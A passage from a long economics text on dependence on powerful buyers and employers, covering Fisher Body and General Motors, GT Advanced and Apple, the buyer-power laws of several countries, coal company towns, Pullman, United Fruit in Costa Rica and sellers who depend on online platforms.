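A big customer also brings advantages that are hard to get from many small ones. Large orders keep a plant busy, and the supplier learns by making the same thing many times. Small firms find a few relationships easier to manage than many, and major customers are more likely to share resources with them, according to the American Marketing Association's *How Should Revenues Be Distributed Across Customers* (2018). A contract with a well-known company can also make it easier for a supplier to borrow, and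 sometimes the customer lends it money directly.

Rivals can push a supplier into a deal that it expects to lose money on. Suppose that if it refuses, a competitor will build the plant instead, grow larger and take other business worth 30 from it. Refusing then costs the supplier 30, while accepting costs it 15 even if the buyer forces the price down. Each supplier would be better off if they all refused, but no single supplier can make the others refuse, and competition authorities would probably treat an agreement to refuse as a cartel.

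### Fisher Body and General Motors

In the most famous example of hold-up, the supplier supposedly exploited the buyer. Around 1919, car makers were moving from open, mostly wooden bodies to closed metal ones, which required specialised stamping machines. General Motors signed a ten-year contract to buy nearly all its closed bodies from Fisher Body at cost plus 17.6%. According to Klein and colleagues, the exclusive deal protected Fisher in case General Motors tried to buy elsewhere, while the price formula protected General Motors from being overcharged by a supplier it couldn't leave.

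Demand for closed cars then grew sharply, and by 1924 they were more than 65% of General Motors' output. According to Klein and colleagues, General Motors thought it was paying too much, and Fisher refused to put its plants beside General Motors' assembly plants. General Motors found this intolerable and bought the rest of the company in 1926. Klein later added that Fisher chose labour-heavy methods because it could charge General Motors 17.6% on top of every wage it paid.

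In *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase, 2000), the economist Ronald Coase went back to the records and concluded that no hold-up had taken place. He showed that Fisher built a series of body plants between 1922 and 1925 close to General Motors' plants in Flint, Lansing, St. Louis and elsewhere. General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919. Three of the Fisher brothers sat on General Motors' board by 1924 and one ran Cadillac from 1925, and they would probably not have been given those jobs if they had been cheating the company.

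Ownership is a weaker part of this argument than the locations of the plants. For five years, a voting trust kept General Motors from using its 60% stake against the Fishers' wishes, and Klein and colleagues had already mentioned the stake and the brothers' continued control. Coase did find one real dispute, in late 1925, when General Motors wanted to replace Fisher's Detroit plant with one in Flint. The brothers preferred to expand in Detroit, probably in part because it was better placed to supply their other customers.

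*Asset Specificity and Holdups* (Klein 2009) gives a different account of General Motors' dealings with Fisher. When General Motors asked for plants next to its own in 1922, Fisher resisted and got General Motors to pay half the extra capital cost. The old price formula still included a return on that capital, so Fisher gained a great deal. Klein considers this payment the proceeds of a hold-up. To Coase it looks like an ordinary way of preventing a hold-up, because businessmen had told him in the 1930s that customers normally paid for equipment that only they could use.

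Coase was the most prominent critic of the standard account, but Langlois (2018), in *The Fisher Body Case and Organizational Economics*, counts at least five papers in 2000 that attacked it. The original story about distant plants now looks wrong, though it is harder to say whether the 1922 bargain was too generous to Fisher.

Coase thought that long-term contracts and concern for future business usually keep hold-up in check. His favourite example was A. O. Smith, which made car frames in Milwaukee. General Motors was its main customer and much of its equipment suited only General Motors' cars, but the two companies got along for decades without merging. The case is good evidence that hold-up is avoidable, but it doesn't show that A. O. Smith could have done without General Motors' business.

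The Fishers also worried about depending on a few large buyers. Before the First World War, they feared that Ford and General Motors would start making their own bodies and leave them with only the smaller car makers as customers. They set up a company to develop a car engine and hid its purpose by making truck engines. In 1926, they and Fisher's other directors told shareholders that General Motors would be free to buy elsewhere when the contract ran out in 1929, and recommended selling.

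### Apple and GT Advanced Technologies

GT Advanced Technologies made furnaces for growing sapphire, a very hard, scratch-resistant crystal. In the autumn of 2013 it agreed to run its own furnaces to make sapphire for Apple, in a building that Apple owned in Arizona. GT told investors that it would supply sapphire for consumer electronics only to Apple, which would pay it about $578 million in advance (GT Advanced Technologies, 2013).

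The advance was in effect a loan, which GT had to repay over five years from 2015. Apple didn't guarantee to buy any particular amount, but GT had to keep enough capacity ready. Laser Focus World's *GT Advanced Technologies signs multiyear contact with Apple* quotes GT's reasons for accepting. GT expected much lower profit margins than it made on furnaces, but it wanted a steady income and thought the deal would help it diversify, even though the new business would have only one customer.

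GT filed for bankruptcy on 6 October 2014. Its chief operating officer, Daniel Squiller, gave the court a statement that the companies tried to keep secret. Squiller wrote that GT had started out negotiating to sell furnaces to Apple and ended up with a "heads I win, tails you lose" deal whose terms Apple dictated. Apple called nine of the statements "scandalous" and "defamatory", according to Fortune's *Apple told its sapphire supplier put on your big boy pants* (2014). Fortune's *Apple and GTAT what went wrong* (2014) reported that the judge found Squiller's descriptions weren't egregious enough to keep sealed and released them.

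Squiller was speaking for a bankrupt company that wanted to get out of its contract, and GT had serious problems of its own. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC 2019) found that GT had repeatedly missed Apple's performance milestones and had misclassified more than $300 million of debt to Apple. It also charged GT and its former chief executive with misleading investors about the company's ability to supply the sapphire.

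These records don't show a clear case of hold-up, which means changing the terms after the other side has invested. Squiller's main complaint was about the terms GT had signed. The case does show why a loan from the buyer is poor protection. If the supplier in the worked example borrows the 100 from its buyer, it still owes 100 when the buyer takes fewer units or the plant doesn't work properly. The supplier would be much safer if the buyer paid for the plant outright.

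Apple also had a lot to lose, having advanced GT $439 million by the time the two companies settled. The settlement gave Apple a way to recover the money, without interest. The Christian Science Monitor's *Apple reaches deal with GT Advanced Technologies to end sapphire production* reported that GT would stop making sapphire, return to selling equipment and no longer have to supply only Apple.

### When the supplier's workers pay

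A supplier that has to cut its price may recover some of the lost revenue by holding down its workers' pay. In *Wage Stagnation and Buyer Power* (2018), the sociologist Nathan Wilmers looked for this effect by following how pay changed at American companies as they came to rely more on large buyers. Contracts between companies are usually secret, but since the late 1970s accounting rules have required publicly traded companies to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of their revenue. Wilmers used these disclosures to measure each company's reliance on large buyers.

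Wilmers wrote in The Hill's *The hidden culprit behind stagnant wages* that a 10% increase in a supplier's reliance on large buyers was associated with a 1.2% fall in its workers' wages, and that wages fell further the longer the relationship lasted. The losses fell mainly on workers without a college degree.

The big buyers may not have caused the fall in wages. A struggling company might cut pay and lose its smaller customers at the same time, which would make it appear more reliant on its big ones. Wilmers therefore looked at mergers between buyers, which concentrate a supplier's customers without the supplier doing anything. Wages at suppliers fell after these mergers too. This is better evidence, although buyers sometimes merge because their whole industry is shrinking, which would also hurt suppliers.

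*Big Businesses Push Down Prices, and Perhaps Wages* (2018) reports that Wilmers still found a link between large buyers and lower pay after accounting for companies' foreign revenue. Foreign competition could have held down pay too while large buyers were growing, but the link appeared even in logistics, where American trucking companies don't compete with Chinese ones. It also remained after Wilmers controlled for workers' education and occupation.

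Wilmers estimates that dependence on large buyers accounts for about 10% of the wage stagnation in American companies outside finance since the 1970s. The estimate is based only on publicly traded companies that report their payroll, so it may not hold for small private suppliers, whose position could be worse. The data also don't show which buyers used their power.

In an interview for MIT Sloan's *The consolidation of corporate buyers is driving income inequality*, Wilmers described two kinds of large buyer that had become more common. Retailers such as Walmart press suppliers for lower prices, while technology companies employ well-paid programmers themselves and buy cleaning and catering from other firms. In both cases, suppliers' workers may gain little from bargaining with their own employer if it has no money to spare. Florida tomato pickers instead negotiated with buyers such as Taco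 Bell and Whole Foods for higher tomato prices to pay for better wages.

### Do suppliers do better with fewer customers?

Using data disclosed under the same rules, the accounting researcher Panos Patatoukas reached a much more positive conclusion. *Customer-Base Concentration* (Patatoukas 2012) found that suppliers with a few major customers were more profitable than those whose sales were more spread out. The study covered 45,442 supplier-customer relationships between 1977 and 2006. On average, each supplier had 1.8 major customers, each providing 22% of its sales.

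Suppliers with more concentrated customer bases had a 2.2% higher return on assets and a 4.7% higher return on equity, according to strategy+business's *Suppliers Benefit from Having Just a Few Big Customers*. They made less on each sale before overheads, as one would expect if big buyers were getting lower prices. But they more than made up for this by spending less on selling and administration, holding less stock and turning their spending into cash faster.

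Patatoukas studied only companies making an operating profit, which probably excludes the companies that a demanding customer has hurt most. In *Customer-base concentration, profitability and distress across the corporate life cycle*, Irvine, Park and Yildizhan (2013) included loss-making companies, which made up 22% of their observations. Like Patatoukas, they found that a more concentrated customer base was associated with higher returns among profitable companies, but the relationship reversed in the full sample.

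Young companies did worst. Among those that had been on the stock market for seven years or less, the average return on assets was −8.9% for the fifth with the most concentrated customers and −0.7% for the fifth with the least concentrated. Selling and administrative costs took up 69% of sales in the most concentrated group and 38% in the least concentrated.

Irvine and colleagues think young suppliers spend heavily on staff and systems to serve a particular customer, and can't cut those costs when its orders fall. If the relationship lasts, the spending pays off. Part of the improvement with age may occur because companies whose relationships failed have disappeared from the data.

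Cohen and Li found in *Customer-Base Concentration, Investment, and Profitability* (2020) that suppliers' profits rose with the concentration of their sales among major government customers but fell with concentration among major corporate customers.

Patatoukas and Wilmers can both be right, because a supplier's profits and its workers' wages can move in opposite directions. Suppose a supplier with a $30 million payroll starts selling a larger share of its output to one buyer and gives that buyer discounts worth $1 million a year. Dealing with fewer customers saves the supplier $900,000 a year, and paying its workers 1.2% less saves another $360,000. After the discounts, the supplier's annual profit is $260,000 higher.

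A supplier with high profits may still find it hard to leave its main buyer. When those profits come from delivery schedules and software built around that buyer, the supplier will lose them if it loses the buyer.

### What contracts and the law can do

A supplier can protect itself best before it builds anything. A "take-or-pay" clause makes the buyer pay for a minimum quantity even if it doesn't take delivery. In the worked example, a promise to pay 35 each for seven of the ten units would cover the cost of the plant. GT's contract did almost the reverse, requiring GT to maintain capacity without requiring Apple to order a minimum quantity. The suppliers that most need a take-or-pay clause often have the most trouble getting one.

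Ordinary competition law forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. This applies in principle to buyers, but May and Lee found that authorities rarely use it against them. One exception was in 2011, when Serbia fined two dairy companies over their contracts with farmers. The dairies set prices from their own lists, tested the milk in their own laboratories and could end the contracts at any time, but farmers who disliked a price couldn't leave.

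Germany's rule on relative market power doesn't require proof that the buyer is dominant, but a supplier may wait years for a result. In 2009, after taking over a chain of discount stores, EDEKA demanded from its suppliers what they called "wedding rebates". The Federal Court of Justice didn't rule on the demands until 2018.

French law forbids the abuse of economic dependence, but only if it could affect competition, which is hard to prove when the victim is one small firm. A separate French rule, often more useful to suppliers, makes a company liable for ending an established business relationship without enough notice. The notice gives the supplier time to find other customers, but it doesn't make the supplier's plant any more useful to them.

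Japan forbids companies from abusing a "superior bargaining position". A buyer has roughly this position if losing its business would harm the supplier so badly that the supplier has to accept even very unfavourable demands. In 2020 Amazon's Japanese business settled such a case by agreeing to return about ¥2 billion to some 1,400 suppliers.

Such rules can go too far. In the OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels* (2024), the Japanese law professor Kazuhiko Fuchikawa warned that superior bargaining position could become a catch-all. Australia's delegate suggested that a buyer imposes its terms when the seller has no alternative. The chair objected that every sole buyer would then be guilty of abuse. The economist Nancy Rose would generally allow hard bargaining unless the buyer had gained its position unfairly or was restricting sellers' other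 options.

The last of these is the easiest to recognise. Chile told the same meeting about milk processors whose bonuses and penalties discouraged farmers from switching. A buyer that punishes sellers for dealing with its rivals makes them more dependent, whereas offering a low price uses power the buyer already has.

The European Union took a narrower approach with its 2019 directive on unfair trading practices in food supply, which bans specific practices when the buyer is much larger than the supplier. For example, the buyer can't cancel an order for perishable food with less than 30 days' notice or change important terms without the supplier's agreement. These rules are fairly easy to apply because nobody has to prove that the buyer is powerful or that competition suffered. But the directive doesn't set prices, so a buyer can still demand a lower price in the next contract.

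Since 2013, Britain's Groceries Code Adjudicator has enforced a code of conduct for the largest supermarkets. In 2016 the adjudicator found that Tesco had seriously broken the code by delaying payments to suppliers, but couldn't fine it because the delays predated the power to issue fines. In the adjudicator's annual survey, the share of suppliers who had experienced a problem under the code fell from 79% in 2014 to 41% in 2019, though the survey can't show how much of that drop was due to the adjudicator.

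### Why suppliers rarely complain

A supplier that takes its main customer to court or reports it to an authority may lose far more than it could win. The imaginary firm described earlier would be $1.2 million a year worse off without its buyer. Suppose the buyer has wrongly deducted $50,000 from its payments, and the firm is certain to get the money back if it complains. If complaining raises the chance of losing the buyer by just five percentage points, the expected cost is $60,000 in the first year alone. A supplier that depends more heavily on its buyer will therefore put up with larger abuses.

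A law against retaliation helps suppliers only a little, because the buyer can punish a complaint by letting a contract run out or ordering less next season, and it will usually have a plausible commercial reason. A complaint can also help the buyer's other suppliers, but the supplier that makes it takes all the risk, so each would rather another went first.

Confidentiality partly protects suppliers who complain. The EU directive lets suppliers ask the authorities to keep their identity confidential and lets trade associations complain on their behalf, and the British adjudicator also protects the identity of suppliers who come forward. But if a supermarket buys a particular kind of cheese from only two dairies, it can probably guess which one complained. An authority can avoid singling out a supplier by investigating on its own initiative and asking all the suppliers for their records.

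Firms that have already lost the customer have less to fear, but they may still have to keep quiet. When GT filed for bankruptcy, it refused to explain its failure publicly because of confidentiality clauses in its Apple contracts, according to Lincoln Daily News. Its account became public only because a judge unsealed it.

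## What company towns show about workers with one employer

A supplier can lock itself in by building a plant that suits only one buyer. Workers in a company town usually had no such investment, but they relied on one firm for their wages, their homes and often their groceries, so losing a job could mean losing all three. Economists who went back to the records of American coal mining found that some miners had very little choice of employer, while others changed mines often. This is more complicated than the textbook account, which often uses company towns as the standard example of monopsony.

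### How a coal town worked

Coal was often in places where few people lived, so mining companies had to build housing before they could hire anyone. In a history of coal company towns, the economist Lawrence Boyd explains that a single firm rented out the houses, ran the store, hired the police and collected the garbage. In the early 1920s, 65 to 80% of miners in southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns, compared with 10 to 20% in most of the Midwest, which was already more settled.

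A miner could normally keep a company house only while working for the company. Leases usually let the company end them on five days' notice, and many barred non-employees from living in the houses. Some companies also made rules for the roads into town, and some turned away peddlers and deliveries from independent stores. Companies commonly evicted striking miners.

Scrip was a kind of private money that miners could spend at the company store. In the nineteenth century, some employers paid workers only in scrip or store credit, according to History Matters' *Store Pay Is Our Ruin*. *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?* (Fishback, 1986) explains that this had become less common in coal mining by the early 1900s. By then, scrip was usually an advance for miners who ran short before payday, and they received the rest of their wages in cash.

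In West Virginia in 1908, some saloons and independent storekeepers bought scrip for 65 to 85% of its face value. A miner who needed cash early might get only $6.50 for $10 of scrip. Fishback points out that miners often sold scrip to buy things the company didn't provide, so the discount doesn't mean the company store was overcharging by that much.

### Pullman, where wages fell and rents did not

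The Pullman company made railway cars in a town it had built for its workers. Before the depression of 1893, it employed 5,816 men there and paid them $305,000 a month, according to the Illinois State Museum's *Pullman Company's Statement*. When customers cancelled their orders, the company cut its workforce from 5,500 to 3,300 and wages by an average of 25%, according to the Pullman Museum's *Labor and Race Relations*, but it didn't reduce rents.

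The payroll figures imply an average wage of about $52 a month. Suppose a worker on that wage paid $14 in rent, leaving $38 for everything else. After a 25% pay cut, the wage would be $39 and the rent still $14, leaving $25, about a third less. History Matters' *Father Knows Best?* notes that the company deducted rent from wages, so the worker couldn't easily put off paying it.

A federal commission investigated the Pullman strike that followed, and Illinois State Museum's *In a House Divided, 1850-1890* reproduces part of its report. The company told the commission that wages and rents were separate matters, and that its reasons for cutting wages did not justify cutting rents. According to *The Strike at Pullman*, the company also argued that outsiders ran the town's stores and that residents could shop wherever they liked.

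Workers could have looked for cheaper rooms elsewhere in Chicago, but the commission found that many were afraid to. They believed that when work was scarce, the company gave it to its own tenants first, so they might lose their jobs if they moved out to save a few dollars in rent.

The pay cut alone is weak evidence of monopsony power. Workers add less to revenue when orders disappear, so an employer in a competitive market might also have cut pay. The unchanged rents are stronger evidence. An ordinary landlord whose tenants had just lost a quarter of their income would have worried about empty houses, but Pullman's tenants also had their jobs as a reason to stay.

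The workers walked out on 11 May 1894, and the American Railway Union supported them with a boycott of trains carrying Pullman cars. About 50,000 railway workers joined, and rail traffic in much of the country nearly stopped, according to *The Pullman Strike and Boycott (June, 1894)*. The federal government obtained an injunction, sent in troops and broke the boycott. The workers had tried joining together, one of Emerson's remedies, but it failed because the government helped the company's side.

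### Did company stores overcharge miners?

A company that owns the local store can cut its workers' real pay without changing their wages. If a miner earns $100 a month and spends $50 at the store, a 10% rise in prices costs about as much as a 5% pay cut.

Fishback argued that competition between mines limited what a company could gain by charging high prices at its store. A miner who is free to move compares everything a mine offers, including wages, rents and prices, so a mine with an expensive store has to pay more or lose workers. On this argument, owning the store gives the company another way to use its power over workers but adds little to that power.

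The best price data come from the US Coal Commission, which surveyed mining districts in 1922. In southern West Virginia, store prices were about 9% higher in the New River district and 5% higher in the Kanawha district than in Charleston, the nearest city. In the other districts, prices were about the same as in the nearest city, or lower. Company stores charged 4.2% more than independent stores in southern West Virginia and 7% more in Alabama.

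Fishback found that freight costs from Charleston to the New River district accounted for about half of the price difference for flour, but only 22% for oats. He also found an operator who cut store prices "to the bone" to attract workers when business was good, as a company would if it had to compete for miners.

But besides food, miners had to buy the black powder they used for blasting, and a 1913 article that Boyd cites found that companies marked it up by an average of 62%. The 1910 census of mines found that many mines lost money on coal and stayed in business by selling goods and services to their workers. Such a company could still have paid a competitive wage after allowing for its prices, but it had a strong reason to keep other sellers out.

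Fishback found little evidence that debt kept miners from leaving. Companies seldom let a debt run for more than two weeks, and most miners had no more than 60% of their pay deducted for scrip. Even so, many miners resented the company stores. William Boal, an economist who has studied these towns, told Marketplace's *In a company town, how much power does the company have?* that many union contracts allowed workers to shop wherever they pleased.

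### How easily could miners leave?

Fishback's argument works only if miners could move. In later work quoted in Bet On It's *Unfettered*, Fishback reports that the number of workers who left coal mines in 1921 was about 115% of the average workforce, almost the same rate as at factories with fewer than 1,000 workers. Marketplace cites a 1923 report that miners in company towns quit at twice the rate of workers in other industries. The figures differ, perhaps because the first includes layoffs and the second counts only workers who quit. Either way, living in a remote place doesn't seem to have kept miners in one job for long.

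Company housing may even have made leaving easier. A miner who bought a house beside an isolated mine would have had trouble selling it, and the company could have cut his pay knowing that. Renting avoided that risk. Fishback adds that companies had their own reason to own the houses, since strikers they couldn't evict could make it harder to hire replacements.

Miners may have gone from one bad job to another, so high turnover doesn't prove that they were leaving for better terms. A better test is whether a mine that cut its pay lost more workers than it otherwise would have. In *Testing for Employer Monopsony in Turn-of-the-Century Coal Mining*, Boal (1995) looked for this in data on nonunion coal mining in West Virginia counties from 1897 to 1932, and estimated workers' short-run and long-run responses separately.

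According to Boal and Ransom's summary in *Monopsony in American Labor Markets*, a mining company that cut wages by 1% would lose at least 2% of its workers within the same year and most of them in the long run. With a short-run elasticity of 2, the markdown formula implies that each worker would add 50% more to revenue than the wage, but the long-run response also mattered to a company that expected to keep mining.

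Boal therefore combined the short-run and long-run gaps in a weighted average. If a company discounts future profits by 10% a year, the short-run gap of 50% gets a weight of about one-eleventh, which contributes about 4.5%. The long-run gap is close to zero, so it adds little. This is roughly how Boal concluded that companies would have pushed wages down by only about 5%.

That conclusion depends on how far ahead the companies planned. A company that intended to close a mine in two years would have had less reason to care about its long-run supply of workers. County data could also miss a few isolated mines with much more power than the rest.

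### Why Boyd found lower real wages

In *The economics of the coal company town*, Boyd (1993) reached a less favourable conclusion by comparing mining districts with each other. The Coal Commission had declined to make this comparison because it thought miners' ways of living differed too much between regions. Boyd found that close to 90% of the items in the commission's price lists were also on sale in other districts, and used those items to build a food price index.

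Food was up to 15% cheaper in districts with few company towns, such as those in Illinois and Ohio, and miners there tended to earn more. After adjusting for food prices, Boyd estimated that real incomes were about 70% higher in a district like Illinois than in districts where company towns were common.

The true gap was probably smaller. Boyd had price data only for food, partly because a fire had destroyed some of the commission's records, and food took up about 45% of a miner's budget in southern West Virginia and about 30% in and around Illinois. If food was 15% cheaper in Illinois, a 70% gap in real income implies that miners there earned about 45% more in dollars. If all other prices were the same, their real incomes would still have been 50 to 55% higher.

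Unions could explain much of it. Illinois miners had negotiated their wages every year since a big strike in 1897–98, while much of West Virginia was nonunion. Boal told Marketplace that in some periods a union miner earned 30 to 40% more than a nonunion one. But company towns helped keep unions out, since miners who tried to organise a union could lose their house as well as their job. Subtracting the effect of unions would therefore also subtract part of the effect of company towns.

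Boyd's explanation was that miners could move between mines in the same district but not so easily between districts. If so, Boal could be right that no single company had much power over its workers, while all the miners in a district still earned less than miners in Illinois. Fishback thought workers were more mobile, and noted that many also moved in and out of coal mining.

Boyd also used data on West Virginia counties from 1901 to 1910 to test the simpler claim that having fewer employers means lower pay. In counties where fewer companies hired, "trackmen" earned less, but miners didn't. The trackmen were apparently boys and young men, who may have found it harder to leave home for another job.

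In his encyclopedia article ten years later, Boyd concluded that company towns hadn't been as exploitative as many writers assumed. He and Fishback disagree about how far miners could move, but both think that quitting and striking gave miners some protection.

### Violence, blacklists and company police

Data on wages and turnover don't record what happened to miners who stayed and complained. Harlan County, Kentucky, became known as Bloody Harlan because of gunfights between miners and coal companies in the 1930s. During another strike there in 1973, a miner said politicians, police and even priests had pressured the strikers. In many company towns, the police worked for the company and residents had no vote on its rules.

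Employers could also blacklist workers by agreeing not to hire them. Burns's 1894 history, *The Pullman Boycott*, has a chapter called "Blacklisting Begins". If employers in a district blacklisted one miner in a hundred for organising, the other 99 could still change jobs. Turnover would hardly change and an estimate like Boal's would still indicate a competitive market, but the other miners would all know that making trouble could keep them from ever working in the district again.

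A company can also use its power to save money on things other than pay, such as safety. Marketplace cites a recent estimate that deaths at work were as much as 83% lower in union mines than in nonunion ones. A miner might quit over a pay cut but still be unable to get the mine's roof made safer, especially if other nearby mines were just as dangerous.

Fishback, Boal and Boyd could measure prices, pay and movement between jobs, but had no comparable measure of how afraid miners were. Their evidence gives good reason to doubt that most miners were trapped by debt or received far less than they would have elsewhere in the district, but it is much weaker evidence that miners were free to demand better terms.

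### Employer power and new machines in Illinois

Illinois coal towns make it easier to separate the effect of having few employers from the effect of company housing, because the coal companies there didn't house their workers. *Labor-Market Power, Deadweight Loss, and Technology Adoption* (Rubens, 2022) covers these towns from 1884 to 1902. Of the towns with mines, 43% had only one coal company. The next village was 6.6 miles away on average, few roads were paved, and passenger trains ran only between major cities, so changing employers usually meant moving.

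Rubens estimated that if the companies had held all the bargaining power, a skilled miner would have added value worth about 26% more than the wage, though the margin of error is wide. But the miners had a union, and its bargaining power was slightly greater than the companies' on average.

The companies seem to have had this power only over skilled miners. Unskilled workers, who loaded coal or looked after mules, earned nearly the same wage across the state, probably because they could do similar work elsewhere. A skilled miner's training was useful only in a coal mine. This is almost the reverse of Boyd's finding in West Virginia, where it was younger workers who earned less when there were few employers. Which workers are most dependent seems to vary with the other jobs available to them.

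Rubens was mainly interested in how employer power affected the use of coal-cutting machines, which became available in 1882. Skilled miners had cut the coal by hand, and a state inspector called the machine "the natural enemy of the coal miner". Here the company was the side at risk of hold-up. Suppose a machine costs $6,000 a year and saves $10,000. If the union can then bargain for half the savings, the company keeps $5,000 and loses $1,000, so it won't buy the machine. If the company can keep 70% of the savings, it gains $1,000 and will buy the machine.

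Rubens used a model to estimate the effect of giving the companies 5% more bargaining power. The share of companies using machines would have risen from 2.1% to 3.1%, but output would still have fallen, because companies would have held down wages by employing fewer miners.

| Estimated effect of 5% more employer power | If machine use stayed the same | If companies could buy more machines |
|---|---|---|
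| Output | −15.7% | −13.8% |
| Workers' gains from their jobs | −23.7% | −22.1% |
| Consumers' gains from buying coal | −12.9% | −11.2% |
| Employers' profits before machine costs | +56.5% | +62.2% |
| Total gains | −1.7% | +0.7% |

The extra machines would have made the total slightly positive, but workers would still have lost more than a fifth of what they gained from their jobs. An economist who looked only at the total could therefore approve of a change that was very bad for miners.

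The strike of 1897–98 partly tests Robinson's model, in which a union wage can raise employment. Miners struck at about a quarter of the mines, and 92% of those mines then raised wages. Output later rose by about a third at the striking mines compared with the others, which fits the model. The striking mines also bought fewer machines, but this result is only weakly significant. Miners didn't choose where to strike at random, and may have picked mines that were about to grow.

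The estimated effect of employer power on mechanisation also depends on the model. In an earlier version, Rubens estimated that machines would have been 11% more profitable with four coal companies in each local market than with one. That suggests less employer power would have encouraged companies to mechanise, whereas the later version suggests the opposite. The later version is more realistic for Illinois because it includes bargaining with a union, but its result may not apply to towns without a union.

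### United Fruit in Costa Rica

The United Fruit Company, an American banana producer, ran a much larger company town. From 1899 to 1984 it held a concession covering almost 9% of Costa Rica's land. It was the only employer there and required its workers to live on the concession. Méndez and Van Patten (2022) found in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development* that the company raised living standards in the area, and that the benefit lasted long after it left.

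The company had picked land that suited bananas, so comparing its land with the rest of the country would be misleading. The researchers instead compared the two sides of a stretch of boundary that the government had redrawn in 1904 to settle a dispute. *Multinationals, Monopsony and Local Development* (Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten, 2020), an earlier version of the study, explains that the new line roughly followed a river. Where an existing plot crossed the river, officials assigned the whole plot to one side. The land was similar on both sides and hardly anyone had lived there before the company came, so any sudden difference at the line was probably due to the company.

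The researchers compared households within five kilometres of the line in four censuses from 1973 to 2011. They counted a household as poor if it fell short of a basic standard in housing, sanitation, education or ability to consume. About 48% of households were poor, but the rate was 12.4 percentage points lower on the company's side. The company left in 1984, but the gap between the two sides shrank by only 56% between 1973 and 2011.

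In a supplement to the published study, Méndez and Van Patten repeated the comparison with imaginary boundaries two and four kilometres from the real one and found no significant differences. When they looked only at places where the boundary and the river diverged, the company's side was still better off. Satellite images showed that the company's former land was 21% brighter at night.

Most of the benefit probably came from schools, hospitals and other services. Between 1947 and 1963 the company spent 23% more per pupil than the government did. It had good reason to keep workers healthy, and its own reports suggest that it paid to educate their children because it was struggling to keep workers. In the early 1920s a manager in one division estimated that labourers stayed less than two months on average. Many could earn good money on coffee farms at harvest time. A 1925 company report recommended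 gardens, schools and entertainment for workers' families to encourage workers to stay.

The researchers tested this explanation by checking whether the company's former districts were better off where its workers had better alternatives. Districts closer to good coffee-growing land did have less poverty in 2000 and 2011. The 2020 version calls this calculation "heroic" and treats it only as suggestive. Being near coffee farms could have helped a district in other ways after the company left.

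The earlier version also used a model of the whole economy to estimate that the company had raised Costa Rica's welfare by 2.9%. If workers had been half as mobile, the company would have lowered it by 6%, because it could have kept its workers while offering them less. These figures depend on many assumptions, but they illustrate how the same employer could help or harm a country depending on how easily its workers could leave.

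United Fruit may have made its workers better off while still paying them less than they were worth. In the model, a company with monopsony power provides more services and keeps wages low. A family that relied on the company's house, school and hospital also had more to lose by leaving, so these services may have made workers more dependent on the company. Hirschman made the same point about generous trading partners.

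### Being able to leave, and having somewhere to go

United Fruit behaved differently in Colombia. According to the 2020 version of the study, armed forces there stopped workers from unionizing or leaving the plantations around Santa Marta and Ciénaga, which are now among the country's poorest cities. The researchers didn't make the same careful comparison in Colombia, so other causes could explain the poverty. But Broadstreet's *Colonial Era Concessions and Present Day Development* reports that similar research on the Congo Free State, where companies could use extreme violence to force people to work, has found harm that persists today.

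The number of employers in a town is therefore a poor guide to their power over workers. A miner in a West Virginia town with one company could be fairly well protected if mines in the next valley were hiring. Pullman's workers lived in a large city, but in a depression they had few other jobs to go to. Boal and Ransom's review of the research, *Monopsony in the Labor Market* (1997), concluded that power based on having few employers is probably rare but occasionally large.

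Having many employers doesn't help workers who aren't allowed to switch between them. American baseball had many teams, but until 1976 a "reserve clause" in players' contracts tied each player to one of them. Boal and Ransom report that players received less than half of the value they added, and possibly as little as a seventh. This gap between pay and value was much larger than the one Boal found in the coal towns. After 1976, players with six years' experience could negotiate with other teams, and by 1989 the gap had fallen close to zero.

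In earlier periods, players' salaries had also risen quickly whenever a rival league appeared, because the reserve clause couldn't stop players from joining it. Salaries usually fell by about half when the rival league closed or merged with the main one.

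## Businesses that depend on online platforms

A platform-dependent business reaches most of its customers through a platform whose owner can change the rules on its own. A shop that sells through Amazon, for example, can leave whenever it likes, but it may stay because most of its customers wouldn't follow it to eBay. App developers, hotels, video makers and publishers can be in the same position.

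### Where the platform's power comes from

Cutolo and Kenney trace the platform owner's power mainly to its control over access to customers. A platform with many sellers attracts shoppers, who in turn attract more sellers, so one or two platforms often end up with most of a market. When they wrote, Apple and Google had 97% of the market for phone operating systems outside China.

The owner also sees every search and sale on the platform, and decides how much of that information to share. It controls how products are ranked, and sellers can only guess what will raise their ranking. Some rankings favour sellers that advertise on the platform, so competing sellers bid against each other until little profit is left. The contract usually lets the owner change fees and conditions with little or no notice.

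A business can join a platform by listing a product or uploading a video, which costs almost nothing. Over the years, though, a seller collects reviews, a place in the rankings and knowledge of how the platform works. These are relationship-specific investments, much like a factory that suits only one customer, though the seller may never have decided to make them.

### A buyer's power without buying

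When a platform raises its commission, the seller receives less for each sale, just as when a buyer cuts the price it pays. If the commission on a $40 lamp is 15%, the seller receives $34. At 20% the seller receives $32, about 6% less.

Commissions can also influence sellers' prices. Cutolo and Kenney describe how Amazon paid self-published e-book authors 70% of the price if it was between $2.99 and $9.99, and 35% otherwise. An author received $6.99 from a $9.99 book but only $3.85 from a $10.99 one. To earn $6.99 a copy at the 35% rate, the author would have had to charge almost $20.

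The comparison with a dominant buyer has limits. Robinson's single employer gains by hiring fewer people, but a platform that earns a commission on every sale usually wants its sellers to sell more. Sellers who set their own prices can also pass part of a fee increase on to shoppers, especially if their competitors pay the same fee.

A platform can in some ways do more damage than a buyer, because a buyer that drops a supplier takes away only its own orders, while a platform can cut a seller off from thousands of people who still want the product. Amazon and Booking.com pass messages between sellers and customers through anonymous addresses, so a seller may not know how to reach those people directly. A video maker whose YouTube channel is blocked can't use it to tell subscribers where to go instead.

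Cutolo and Kenney think ordinary suppliers are better protected than businesses that depend on platforms, because suppliers can often choose between several large buyers and have contracts that bind both sides. But some supply contracts give the supplier less protection than this suggests. GT's contract with Apple, for example, didn't require Apple to order any minimum amount.

Sellers can lose access to a platform without doing anything wrong. In January 2019, after agreeing to sell more of Apple's products, Amazon told small firms selling refurbished Apple products that it would remove their listings. *Competing on Platforms* (Cutolo, Hargadon and Kenney, 2021) quotes one of these sellers, who had sold over a million dollars' worth of iPods on Amazon since 2011. It also describes a seller of weapon accessories whose account Amazon suspended after a rival hacked it and posted fake five-star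 reviews. The seller estimated that it lost about $150,000 in sales because of the suspension.

### When Amazon sells the same product

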